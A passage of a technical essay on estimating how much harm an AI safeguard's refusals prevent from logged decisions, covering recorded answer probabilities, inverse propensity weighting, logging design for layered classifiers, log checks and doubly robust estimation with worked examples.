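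However, the model must give p enough weight. Many machine-learning methods shrink coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. If they shrink the coefficient on p, the fitted score moves back towards e(X), and some of the confounding returns. Herren and Hahn's one-feature regression, fitted without shrinkage, avoids this problem.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, also rely on known randomisation when comparing language models. They consider logs in which users' characteristics affect both which model they use and how its output is judged. They prove that a small randomised experiment, together with a simulator that runs the candidate models on stored contexts, is enough for a valid comparison. The large log of ordinary use only makes the comparison more precise.

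### When an estimated score is enough

If the log doesn't record the probability p, an estimated score is enough as long as there is overlap, the log contains every input that both affected the decision and bears on harm, and there is enough data to learn the score well.

The first condition requires the log to include only the inputs that affected whether the safeguard refused and also indicate how dangerous the request was, beyond what the other logged features already reflect. Account history, previous refusals and the rest of the conversation are likely examples. The log can omit server load if the system refuses more requests when its servers are busy but busy hours are no more dangerous than quiet ones. It can also omit things that make a request dangerous but that the safeguard couldn't detect, such as a grudge the user has never mentioned.

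The second condition is hardest to meet where refusals are most common. Estimating a true score of 0.9 as 0.88 makes the weight about 2% too large, but estimating a true score of 0.1 as 0.08 makes it 25% too large. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) prove in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that the resulting bias is at most the typical (root-mean-square) error in the score, divided by the smallest probability of the actions the target policy would take.

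The score is harder to estimate when each request is described by many features. Su and colleagues found that, with logistic regression, the estimated score is reliably better than the true one only if the number of cases is at least on the order of the square of the number of features. If an analyst represents each request by 1,000 numbers, that is about a million requests. Their proposed correction lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, which reduces the requirement to about 32,000 requests. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and both results assume that the logistic model has the right form.

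Splitting the log into small groups has a similar drawback. Zhou and colleagues prove that conditioning the estimated policy on more information lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones. Suppose an analyst divides requests that each had a recorded 0.1 probability of being answered into groups of ten, and uses the share answered in each group as the estimated probability. The chance that a group contains no answers is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Such groups add no harm to the estimated total, so the estimate is 35% too low on average. Weighting by the recorded probability would avoid this bias.

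Narita and colleagues advise choosing a propensity score that overfits "to some extent" and trying several methods to see which is most efficient. This is risky for refusals, because the narrowest interval may come from a model that has memorised the log and therefore estimates almost no prevented harm.

### When only p or an exact replay will do

If the safeguard used a hidden input that is related to harm, the analyst needs the probabilities the system actually used. Without them, the best option is usually a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much a hidden input of a given strength could change the result.

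The company can also recover p by an exact replay if it kept all the inputs. It would run the same version of the decision code, with the same thresholds and model weights, on the inputs the safeguard received at the time. The replay must use the account's history as it stood then, since a later version may include warnings triggered by the request under study. It must also calculate the probability of an answer, because repeating the decision once gives only a yes or a no.

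*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising systems, explains why recording the probabilities is worthwhile. It distinguishes probabilities that engineers know because they designed the system from those they must estimate from data. Estimates are notoriously hard to get right when a variable is continuous or has many possible values, as the text of a request does.

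Undated rule changes can cause the same error as a missing flag. Suppose a company receives 10,000 similar requests in each of two weeks. In the first week it answers 90% of them, and harm follows 2% of the answers. In the second week it learns of an attack in progress and answers only 10%, and harm follows 10% of the answers. If the log doesn't show when each request arrived or which rule applied, the analyst estimates a score of 0.5 for all of them. From the 280 recorded harms, the analyst then estimates that answering every request would have led to 560 harms, while the recorded probabilities would have given the correct total of 1,200.

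Strehl and colleagues show that changing the refusal rule over time is harmless, and even useful, if the same kinds of request keep arriving throughout. A system that always refuses one day and always answers the next can then be treated as if it chose by coin toss, and an analyst can estimate the average score without knowing the dates. This can create overlap where neither rule had any. But companies often tighten their safeguards because requests have become more dangerous, and averaging over the dates then leaves the estimate confounded. Splitting the log by date would remove that confounding, but it would also remove the overlap if each rule always made the same choice for the same request.

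Human overrides are harder still to handle, because a person's decision usually has no known probability. Ma and colleagues mention occasional overrides as a common reason why logs omit part of what determined the action. Suppose reviewers read the replies to flagged accounts before the system sends them, and stop 300 of the 400 that would have led to harm. The log still shows p = 0.1 for these requests, so the remaining 100 harms count as 1,000, and the estimate for all accounts falls from 4,800 to 1,800.

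In this case, the average weight falls to 0.97, which is a warning because chance alone would move it by only about 0.004. But an analyst who accepts anything between 0.95 and 1.05 would miss the problem, and nobody could tell from such a small shortfall that the estimate has lost more than half of the harms. Replaying the software wouldn't help, because it would return 0.1 again. It would help to let a random draw with a known probability make the final decision after the reviewer has given an opinion, because p would then take that opinion into account as one more hidden input.

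### The target policy needs probabilities too

Even with p in the weight's denominator, the analyst must be able to use the log to calculate the numerator, which is the target policy's probability of the logged action.

When the target policy changes only one part of the safeguard, this can be easier than it sounds. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows that any factor common to the old and new systems cancels. Suppose a classifier lets a request through with probability 0.2, and the model behind it then answers with an unknown probability m. A new classifier would let the request through with probability 0.6. The weight for an answer is

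(0.6 × m)/(0.2 × m) = 3

so nobody needs to know m, as long as the model itself stays the same. For "answer everything", m doesn't cancel, because that policy would override the model's own refusals as well.

For some target policies, the analyst needs only p. For example, a company might ask how many harms would occur if it doubled every request's chance of an answer, up to a maximum of 1. In the example log, the chance would rise to 1 for ordinary accounts and 0.2 for flagged ones, and the estimate would be 800 + 800 = 1,600 harms. The analyst can calculate this without seeing the flag.

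But even a perfect record of p isn't enough to evaluate a policy that depends directly on an input missing from the log. Suppose a company wants to evaluate a rule that answers every account with fewer than three previous warnings. If the log omits the number of warnings, the analyst can't tell which requests the rule would answer. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) allows the logging policy to depend on unobserved information but requires that the target policy does not.

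## How to record the probabilities

A safeguard that decides at random has to calculate p before it can act, so storing p takes almost no extra work. It is harder to make sure the stored number is the probability of what the user actually received. Other parts of the system can change the action after the safeguard has chosen it, and the information it used to choose may have changed by the time anyone analyses the log.

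### What to store at each step

Suppose an account with two earlier warnings asks for a script that scans a network for open ports. The safeguard can answer, hand the request to a weaker model or refuse. A complete record might look like this:

| Step | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Keys for the request and the episode | r-4821, e-310 |
| The safeguard gathers its inputs | A copy of the values it used | Risk score 0.83, two warnings |
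| It applies its rule | Policy version | Version 14 |
| The rule gives probabilities | The probability of every action | Answer 0.1, weaker model 0.3, refuse 0.6 |
| The system draws a random number | The number, or the seed that generated it | 0.07 |
| The number selects an action | Action drawn | Answer |
| Later stages intervene | Any override, and what caused it | Output classifier stopped the reply |
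| The user receives something | Action delivered | Partial answer |
| Evidence of harm arrives, or doesn't | Harm label and its date | No harm after 90 days |

The draw of 0.07 selects an answer because it is below 0.1. A draw between 0.1 and 0.4 would have sent the request to the weaker model, and a higher draw would have led to a refusal. Engineers should store the action probabilities at full precision, because rounding 0.014 to 0.01 raises the weight from 71 to 100, and rounding 0.004 to two decimals gives zero.

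The log needs separate fields for the action drawn and the action delivered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* distinguishes blocks before Claude responds from those midway through a reply, when the user may already have read part of it. The log should also show which layer refused. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testing software supports Fable 5's fallbacks, only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the fallback model, so the user gets no second answer if the model itself writes a refusal.

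Outside developers can't fill in most of this record. The example of a blocked Fable 5 request in Anthropic's developer documentation includes a category and a short explanation, but no probability.

The key matters because harm labels arrive long after the decision. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that chose news stories for the MSN home page. The service wrote each decision record immediately, waited a fixed time for a click, and then joined the two by their key. The wait was the same for every story, because otherwise stories that attract fast clicks would have looked better than they were. MSN waited ten minutes and a safeguard might need to wait months, but the same rule applies. Labelling answers after 90 days and refusals after 30 would make refusals look too useful.

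Waiting a long time to see whether harm occurs conflicts with deleting conversations after 30 days. But estimating harm under "answer everything" requires only the action, the recorded probability p and the harm label, so a company could keep a short record without the text. It would still need some way to match a later attack to the right record, which would reduce privacy.

### Faults that Microsoft reproduced

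Agarwal and colleagues insist on recording the inputs, action and probability at the moment of decision because they had seen other methods fail. Some systems stored a reference to a database entry instead of its value, and another process then updated the entry. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would then record their choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice.

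To measure the damage, they split a day of MSN data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They introduced one fault at a time into the training data, trained a policy on the result, and estimated its performance with inverse propensity weighting. They then estimated its performance on the test data. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Gap between training and test estimates |
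|---|---|---|
| Decision used as a feature | Added a feature equal to 1 for the chosen story and 0 for the others | 8.7 times |
| Incorrect probability | Overrode 10% of actions and left the probabilities alone | 3.0 times |
| Deleted feature | Removed users' demographic details | 2.4 times |
| Uneven delay | Moved clicks on the two most popular stories ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Modified feature | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of the data with default values | 1.2 times |

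The worst fault in a propensity model is including a feature that results from the decision being predicted, and this could easily happen with a refusal log. Anthropic's refusal category, for example, exists only once a classifier has refused, so a model that includes it will predict those refusals perfectly without identifying what caused them.

Agarwal and colleagues found the threefold gap for a new policy they had trained on the faulty data, and training favours policies that look good because of the fault. Evaluating a fixed policy such as "answer everything" avoids that problem, so overriding 10% of refusals won't necessarily make an estimate of prevented harm three times too large, though the error can still be large.

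Suppose a bug turns a random 10% of the refusals to flagged accounts in the example log into answers. The system then answers 3,800 of these requests instead of 2,000, and 760 lead to harm. If the log still shows p = 0.1, those 760 harms count as 7,600, and the estimate for all accounts is 8,400 instead of 4,800. The true chance of an answer was 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and dividing 760 by 0.19 gives the correct 4,000 for flagged accounts. Engineers can make this correction only if they know that the overrides were random and how often they happened.

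### Safeguards with several layers

In a system like Fable 5, a request may have to pass an input classifier, the model's own judgement and an output classifier. If these let it through with probabilities g, m and s, each given that the request has reached that layer, the chance of a full answer is

p = g × m × s

The formula can give the wrong probability if two layers share a random number. Suppose the input and output classifiers each let half of the requests through, and the model never refuses. With separate draws, a quarter of requests get an answer, so the weight is 4. With one shared draw, every request that passes the first classifier also passes the second, so half get an answer and the weight should be 2. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by including each application's ID in the seed of its random number generator, so that separate uses of their service don't make correlated choices.

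The model's own probability, m, is the hardest to find. The probability of a particular reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and m is the sum of these products over every possible reply that counts as an answer. There are far too many such replies to add up.

These refusals vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). At temperature 1, the verdict ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") differed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, it differed for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Five seeds also often miss rare responses. If a model complies 2%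 of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing any compliance in five tries is only about 10%.

One way to make m readable is to train the model to mark its choice at the start of its reply. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a model that begins every reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for responses. The system can then store the probability of that first token as a single number. The rest of the reply doesn't always match the token, but this isn't a problem if the analyst treats the token as the action and whatever follows as part of the outcome.

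### Reported and recomputed token probabilities

Even a single token's probability is hard to recover later. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use one program to generate replies and another to recalculate their probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two such programs running the same model weights. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

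*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest disagreements are much greater in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, because tiny numerical differences can change which parts a model uses. The paper's correction requires the raw value recorded when the system sampled the token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that probabilities from commercial services also often fluctuate between identical requests, because they depend on what else the server is processing and which machine handles the request.

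The reported probability can also be wrong from the start, because some sampling settings make it differ from the probability the system actually used to draw the token (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose a model gives its "respond" token a probability of 0.1 and its "refuse" token 0.9, but the system samples at temperature 0.5. That setting squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the real chance of responding is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%. A logged response should then get a weight of 82, but an analyst who used the reported 0.1 would give it a weight of 10.

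This work has clear consequences for refusal logs, though none of it is about refusals. If p depends on a model's output, the system should store the value of p it used, after applying all sampling settings, because rerunning the same version later may give a different value. Fixed thresholds are also affected, since a request that scores just under the cutoff on one machine might score just over it on another. This kind of randomness can't supply the weights because nobody knows its probabilities.

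### Running the model again

If nobody stored p, the company could estimate it by running the system again on the same inputs, perhaps 20 times, and counting the answers. But at p = 0.1, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 runs produces an answer, in which case the estimate of p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined. When at least one run produces an answer, the estimated weight averages 11.5 instead of 10.

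Astronomers estimate weights this way when a survey can't observe every object. They rerun the target-selection algorithm many times and count how often it picks each object, as *Confronting missing observations with probability weights* (2019) explains. Counting the original answer as one more run is a simple way to avoid dividing by zero. With c answers in K reruns, the weight is then (K + 1)/(c + 1). At p = 0.1 and K = 20, this weight averages 8.9 instead of 10, so the estimate is about 11% too low.

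Neu and Bartók (2015), in *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights*, removed the bias by rerunning each request until the same action occurs again. The number of runs averages exactly 1/p. Only answers that led to harm need reruns, because every other row adds zero to Σ AY/p. In the example log, the analyst would rerun each of the 1,120 requests whose answers led to harm until it was answered again. The total number of runs, about 4,800 on average, would be the estimate of harm under "answer everything".

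The result is noisier than one based on recorded probabilities. The standard error of the estimated 3,680 prevented harms would rise from about 180 to about 262. Some requests will also take a very long time. Capping the number of runs limits this, but Neu and Bartók show that it brings back some bias. With a cap of 20, the average weight at p = 0.1 is 8.8 instead of 10.

A judge also has to decide whether each rerun produced an answer, and small errors matter when answers are rare. If the true chance of an answer is 1% and the judge mistakes 2% of refusals for answers, the reruns stop too early and the average weight is about 34 instead of 100.

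### One deliberate draw

A simpler method does not need m. The company can add a gate that uses one random draw to let each request through with a known probability g, and define the action as "let through" or "stopped" at that gate. Anything that happens after the gate, including a refusal by the model, is part of the outcome. The analyst counts the harms among the requests let through and divides that count by g.

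The estimate depends on which probability is used. Suppose the gate lets flagged accounts through with probability 0.2, and the model answers a random half of the requests that reach it. The overall chance of an answer is then 0.1. If 400 harms occur, dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of 2,000 harms if the gate lets everyone through, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4,000 if the system answers everyone. The gate therefore prevents 1,600 harms beyond those the model's own refusals prevent. A company deciding whether to keep the gate needs this figure.

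Human reviewers can also count as part of the outcome. In the earlier example, where reviewers stopped 300 of 400 harmful replies to flagged accounts, the estimate of 1,800 was wrong for "answer everything". It is correct for opening the gate and keeping the reviewers, provided they would catch the same share of harmful replies with ten times as many to read.

The gate should also give the same verdict when a user tries again. Retrying is a normal part of these products. Anthropic's help page says users can edit a blocked message and resend it, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists three ways for developers to retry a refused request on another model.

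The system can avoid giving persistent users a new draw each time by computing the random number from a secret key and the episode's identifier, so every attempt in the episode gets the same number. But rewording the request can still change its risk score, and therefore g. If g rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a user with a draw of 0.2 is refused the first time and gets through the second. With a fixed draw, the chance of getting through at least once is the highest g among the attempts the user would make if refused each time. If the system lets g fall during an episode but never rise, that chance is the first g, and the analyst can use one row per episode.

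This rule disadvantages harmless users whose first message looked suspicious, because they can't fix the problem by explaining. A time limit on episodes would help. The rule also doesn't address users who open new accounts.

### Checking the log

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) call verifying the probabilities one of the most critical steps, because recording errors are common. The most direct check is to rerun the draw with the stored random seed and probabilities and see whether it selects the stored action. A single mismatch proves that something is wrong. Comparing the rerun's result with the action delivered also reveals overrides.

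Li and colleagues also used two statistical tests that don't need the seed. The arithmetic-mean test compares the number of answers with the sum of the recorded probabilities. The harmonic-mean test averages

A/p + (1 − A)/(1 − p)

over all requests. The result should be close to 2, because each term averages 1. The average weight, as before, should be close to 1. Here is how five versions of the example log would do on average, with "answer everything" as the target:

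| Fault | Answers minus expected answers | Harmonic mean | Average weight | Estimated harms if all answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4,800 |
| A bug turns 10% of refusals to flagged accounts into answers | +1,800 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 8,400 |
| A faulty join attaches probabilities to requests at random | 0 | 4.28 | 2.14 | 3,236 |
| The log stores p = 0.5 for every refusal | −4,000 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 4,800 |
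| Reviewers stop 300 harmful answers to flagged accounts and release 300 harmless ones | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1,800 |

In a correct log of this size, chance alone would typically move the first figure by about 95, the second by 0.008 and the third by 0.004.

The arithmetic-mean test misses the faulty join because shuffling the probabilities doesn't change their sum. Running the test separately for each value of p would catch it, since the system would appear to answer 74% of the requests whose recorded probability is 0.1. Storing 0.5 for every refusal doesn't affect the estimate for "answer everything", which never uses those values, but it would affect the estimate for any policy that refuses some requests.

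No test detects the reviewers' swap, because the tests don't use harm labels and the swap doesn't change the number of answers. The tests fail to detect hidden inputs for a similar reason.

The average weight can also be far from 1 when the probabilities are recorded correctly. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes the Criteo dataset mentioned earlier, which covers more than 103 million adverts whose products the company's system chose at random. For adverts with six products, the largest value of 1/p was about 2 × 10¹⁵. The average weight for a policy that picks products uniformly at random was 0.51 (99% margin of error 0.07) when it should have been 1. Lefortier and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the extreme variance of the weights. Most of the total should come from choices so rare that they hardly ever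 appear in the log.

The average weight was proposed for Criteo's data because the arithmetic and harmonic tests require a fixed list of actions, and the candidate products varied from one advert to the next. Those tests are easier to apply to refusals, since the same few actions are usually available.

To save space, Criteo also kept only a random 10% of the adverts that nobody clicked, so analysts have to count each of those ten times. A company that stores every harmful case but only some harmless ones also needs to record the sampling rate. If the example log kept all 1,120 harms and a tenth of the other rows, an analyst who didn't know this would estimate a harm rate of 44% under "answer everything" instead of 4.8%.

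### Systems that record exact probabilities

Running two policies side by side allows a more complete test, because researchers can use one policy's log to predict the other's click rate and compare the prediction with the actual rate. The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO ran two policies for a week in November 2019, randomly using either a uniform random policy or a learning algorithm to recommend clothes. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, released about 26 million records with the probability of each recommendation and the code for both policies. Across all items, the click rate was 0.35% for the random policy and 0.50% for the algorithm.

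An AI company could run two versions of its gate and make the same comparison with harm rates. This would test the probabilities, the harm labels, and how the labels were joined to requests. It would need far more data than a comparison of clicks, because harm is much rarer.

Netflix records probabilities in its current system for choosing artwork and video previews. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, explain that the system sends a small share of traffic to a policy that chooses among the candidates at random, and logs the exact probability of each choice when serving it. In their experience, this matters most for making offline estimates match the results of live experiments. They don't report a comparison with estimated probabilities, so this is an engineering judgement rather than a measured result.

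Their tests show that the match is imperfect. They evaluated three new artwork models on the random traffic, and each raised the estimated reward by more than 1% on at least one type of display. In live experiments lasting at least four weeks, only the model with the largest offline gains produced a statistically significant improvement (0.127%).

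## Doubly robust estimation

Inverse propensity weighting does not use a request's topic, language or other logged features. An analyst can use these features in a model that predicts harm. The model can be badly wrong on its own, but the analyst can measure its errors on the answered requests, weight them by 1/p and add them to its predictions. Statisticians call the result a doubly robust estimate.

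### Predicting harm for every request

The analyst first fits a model m(X) to the answered requests, to predict from the logged features how likely harm is after an answer. The model then makes a prediction for every request, including the refused ones, and the sum

Σ m(X)

is an estimate of the harms under "answer everything". Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. It needs no probabilities, and its variance is usually low because it involves no large weights.

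The weakness is that the model learns from requests the system answered but has to predict harm for the ones it refused. Suppose the example log includes the account flag. Flagged accounts sent only 2,000 of the 74,000 answered requests, so a model designed to avoid overfitting may predict a harm rate for them that is closer to the average, say 15% instead of 20%. The predicted number of harms is then too low by 100 among the answered requests but by 1,000 across all 20,000 flagged requests, and the estimate is 3,800 instead of 4,800.

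If the log omits the flag, the model can only predict the raw harm rate of 1.5% for every request, so the estimate is 1,514 harms, the same as with an estimated propensity score. A better learning algorithm would not help, because all the requests have the same X.

### Adding the weighted errors

For each answered request, the analyst knows the model's error, Y − m(X). Weighting these errors by 1/p estimates the total error over all requests, so the corrected harm rate is the average of

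m(X) + A(Y − m(X))/p

In the log with the flag, the model missed 100 harms among the answered flagged requests. Each of those requests has a weight of 10, so the correction adds 1,000 harms and brings the estimate back to 4,800.

Rearranging the formula shows why it works. For each request it equals

Y(1) + (A/p − 1)(Y(1) − m(X))

The first term is the outcome we want to estimate. The second term averages to zero over the system's random draw, whatever m predicts, because A equals p on average. If m is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

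### The product of two errors

Now suppose nobody recorded p, and the analyst uses an estimated score ê(X) in its place. Assume for the moment that X contains every input that matters. Write e for the true propensity score and μ for the true harm rate at a given X. The average of the formula at that X is

m + e(μ − m)/ê

and subtracting μ gives the bias:

(m − μ)(1 − e/ê)

The first factor is the error in the outcome model and the second is the relative error in the score. If either is zero, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust".

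When the estimated propensity score and the outcome model are both slightly wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate is small because it depends on the product of their errors. For example, if requests have a true score of 0.1 and a true harm rate of 20%, but the analyst estimates them as 0.08 and 15%, weighting alone gives a harm rate of 25%, the model alone gives 15%, and the doubly robust estimate is 21.25%.

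Multiplying the factors can also increase the error. If the estimated score were 0.02, the second factor would be −4, and the doubly robust estimate would be 40%, which is off by 20 percentage points. The model alone would be off by 5. The doubly robust estimate has the larger error whenever the estimated score is less than half the true one.

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a case of this kind. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, about half of whom answered a survey question. The true mean answer was 210, but the mean among respondents was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined the answers and who responded. The analyst could have recovered the originals from these, so no input was missing, but the obvious linear and logistic models had the wrong form.

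| Method | Score model | Outcome model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | – | Wrong | 1.72 |
| Weighting alone | Wrong | – | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 157.21 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 1.75 |

The 157 is due to a few samples with very large weights, but even the median error of the doubly robust estimate was 5.3, compared with 1.2 for the outcome model alone. Both wrong models looked trustworthy in a sample that Kang and Schafer examined. The last row applies to an analyst with recorded probabilities, for whom a wrong outcome model does little harm.

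### Cross-fitting

The derivations so far treat m as fixed in advance. In practice the analyst fits it to the same log, and a flexible model can fit the outcomes exactly. Its errors on the answered requests are then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate equals the model's total. Milder overfitting removes part of the correction.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst randomly divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the model to four of them, and uses it to make the predictions and calculate the weighted errors for the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the results over the whole log. Every request contributes to the estimate, but no request's outcome influences its own prediction. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combines cross-fitting with formulas that, like the doubly robust one, are insensitive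 to small errors in the fitted models.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested both ingredients in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The true effect of being eligible for a retirement savings plan was about $6,889 in household assets. They estimated the score and the outcome with random forests, which average many decision trees:

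| Method | Cross-fitting | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model alone | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting alone | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |

Ahrens and colleagues advise against combining plain weighting with propensity scores from general machine-learning methods, because errors in the scores pass directly into the estimate.

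When data with several records per person are split into parts, each person's records stay in the same part. For refusals, that means splitting by account. Otherwise the model could learn from one request that an account belongs to an attacker, then use this to predict the outcome of that account's next request.

The random split adds some noise to the estimate. In a study of medical spending after a hospital admission, with 176 treated and 228 untreated cases, five different splits gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. Estimates from a log with a handful of harms could vary more, since one part of the split might contain most of them. Ahrens and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with new splits and reporting the median estimate.

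A company can also split the logs by time. Zhan and colleagues fit the outcome model for each decision only to earlier data. If the probabilities are known, this keeps the estimate unbiased even when the system has adjusted its policy in response to results, as a safeguard might after an attack.

### From surveys to logged decisions

Kang and Schafer report that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed the correction for surveys in 1976. Survey designers set the sampling probabilities themselves, so they didn't have to estimate them. In 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version for regressions with missing data, now known as augmented inverse probability weighting. By the end of the 1990s, Robins and colleagues had shown that it gives the right answer in large samples if either of its two models is correct.

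Dudík, Langford and Li, then at Yahoo! Research, applied the method to logged decisions. In their first experiment they turned nine public classification datasets into artificial logs. A policy picked one of the possible labels at random, and the log showed only whether that label was right. They used the logs to estimate the error rate of a classifier whose true error rate they knew, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. Here are the root-mean-square errors for four of the nine:

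| Dataset | Examples | Direct method | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 0.281 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

The doubly robust estimate beat plain weighting on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and was very slightly worse on pendigits. The direct method beat plain weighting only on the two smallest datasets. The outcome models had the advantage of training data with the correct label for every example, which no refusal log can provide.

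The second experiment is closer to a refusal log. Dudík and colleagues had records of visits to an internet portal by about 3.85 million users, who averaged 23.8 visits each. They gave each user a known probability of being observed, based on some 5,000 features, hid the visits of the unobserved users, and tried to recover the average for all users. The problem has the same structure as evaluating "answer everything", with observed users in place of answered requests. Over samples ranging from a few hundred users to nearly 200,000, the doubly robust estimate reduced the root-mean-square error by 13.6% on average. Both methods used the true probabilities, so the whole gain came from lower variance.

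### Two methods with one name

The guarantee of a doubly robust estimator depends on whether the refusal log resembles a survey with known sampling probabilities or a regression with missing data.

With recorded probabilities, the estimate is unbiased however bad the outcome model is, as long as the analyst has used cross-fitting or separate data to fit it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call this situation "perfect logging". The outcome model affects only the variance. Here are five outcome models for the example log, all combined with the recorded p:

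| The model's prediction | Model's total | Weighted errors | Estimated harms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm (plain weighting) | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 202 |
| 1.5% for every request | 1,514 | 3,286 | 4,800 | 199 |
| 19% for every request | 19,000 | −14,200 | 4,800 | 184 |
| 1% for ordinary accounts, 20% for flagged | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 | 183 |
| Certain harm for every request | 100,000 | −95,200 | 4,800 | 397 |

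The second row uses the best prediction available from X when the flag is missing. That prediction is wrong by a factor of three overall, but correcting it with the recorded probabilities removes all of that bias. Even the absurd model in the last row gives 4,800 on average, though with twice the standard error.

When the propensity score is estimated, the doubly robust estimate converges on the right value if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves this for an estimator designed for logs that don't record probabilities. But both models are functions of X, so calling either one correct assumes that X is enough. Kang and Schafer describe this assumption as "the foundation upon which DR procedures rest", and Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, note that for causal questions it amounts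 to assuming no unmeasured confounders.

A hidden input therefore makes both models wrong. When the example log omits the flag, the best outcome model predicts a 1.5% chance of harm for every request. This equals the harm rate among the answered requests, so the model's errors on them add up to zero. Weighting each error by 1/0.74 still gives a total of zero, and the estimate stays at 1,514.

Changing the outcome model does not change the estimate. A prediction of 19% for every request gives a total of 19,000, and the errors weighted by 1/0.74 subtract 17,486, which again leaves 1,514. The direct method, weighting and the doubly robust method all give the same estimate because they rely on the same incomplete X, though an analyst could easily mistake this for confirmation.

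If the log contains p, the analyst can also use it as a feature in the outcome model. In the example log, p identifies the accounts that have the flag, so the model can learn the two harm rates, 1% and 20%. The direct method alone would then give 4,800, but keeping the weighted errors protects the estimate if the model has learned the rates badly.

### How much the model helps when harm is rare

The rearranged formula also shows how much precision the model can add. The system's random draw enters through A/p − 1, which has a variance of 1/p − 1. So for a single request the draw adds a variance of

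(1/p − 1)(Y(1) − m(X))²

Suppose p depends only on X. Averaging over requests with the same X gives

(1/p − 1)[μ(1 − μ) + (μ − m)²]

where μ is again the true harm rate μ(X). Plain weighting sets m to zero, which makes the bracket equal to μ. A perfect model sets m to μ, which leaves μ(1 − μ). The difference, averaged over all requests, is the most that an outcome model can save per request:

E[μ(X)²(1/p − 1)]

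This reduction in variance is the same as the one from estimating the score when p depends only on X, so it is also close to zero when harm is rare. Even a perfect model removes only a share μ of the variance that the draw adds.

For the example log with the flag included, the total variance falls by about 7,200 from 40,700. The standard error of the 4,800 estimate falls from about 202 to 183, almost entirely because of the flagged accounts. If every harm rate were ten times lower, the standard error would fall only from 63.9 to 63.4. Portal visits are far more common than harms, so the 13.6% gain at Yahoo! is a poor guide to the gain a company should expect from its refusal log.

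The table above also shows that the outcome model needs very little information to achieve this. A flat prediction of 19% gives a standard error of 184, nearly as low as a perfect model's, because 19% is about right for the flagged accounts, where the weights are large. Khan and Ugander's normalisation estimates the same correction from the data.

A model would help more if it could identify a small group of very dangerous requests. Suppose the 4,000 potential harms among flagged accounts all came from 5,000 recognisable requests, each with an 80% chance of leading to harm. A perfect model would then cut the standard error to about 109. But a safeguard that could recognise these requests would probably refuse them every time, so the log would contain no answered requests of this kind from which to estimate the harm.

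### Switching and shrinking

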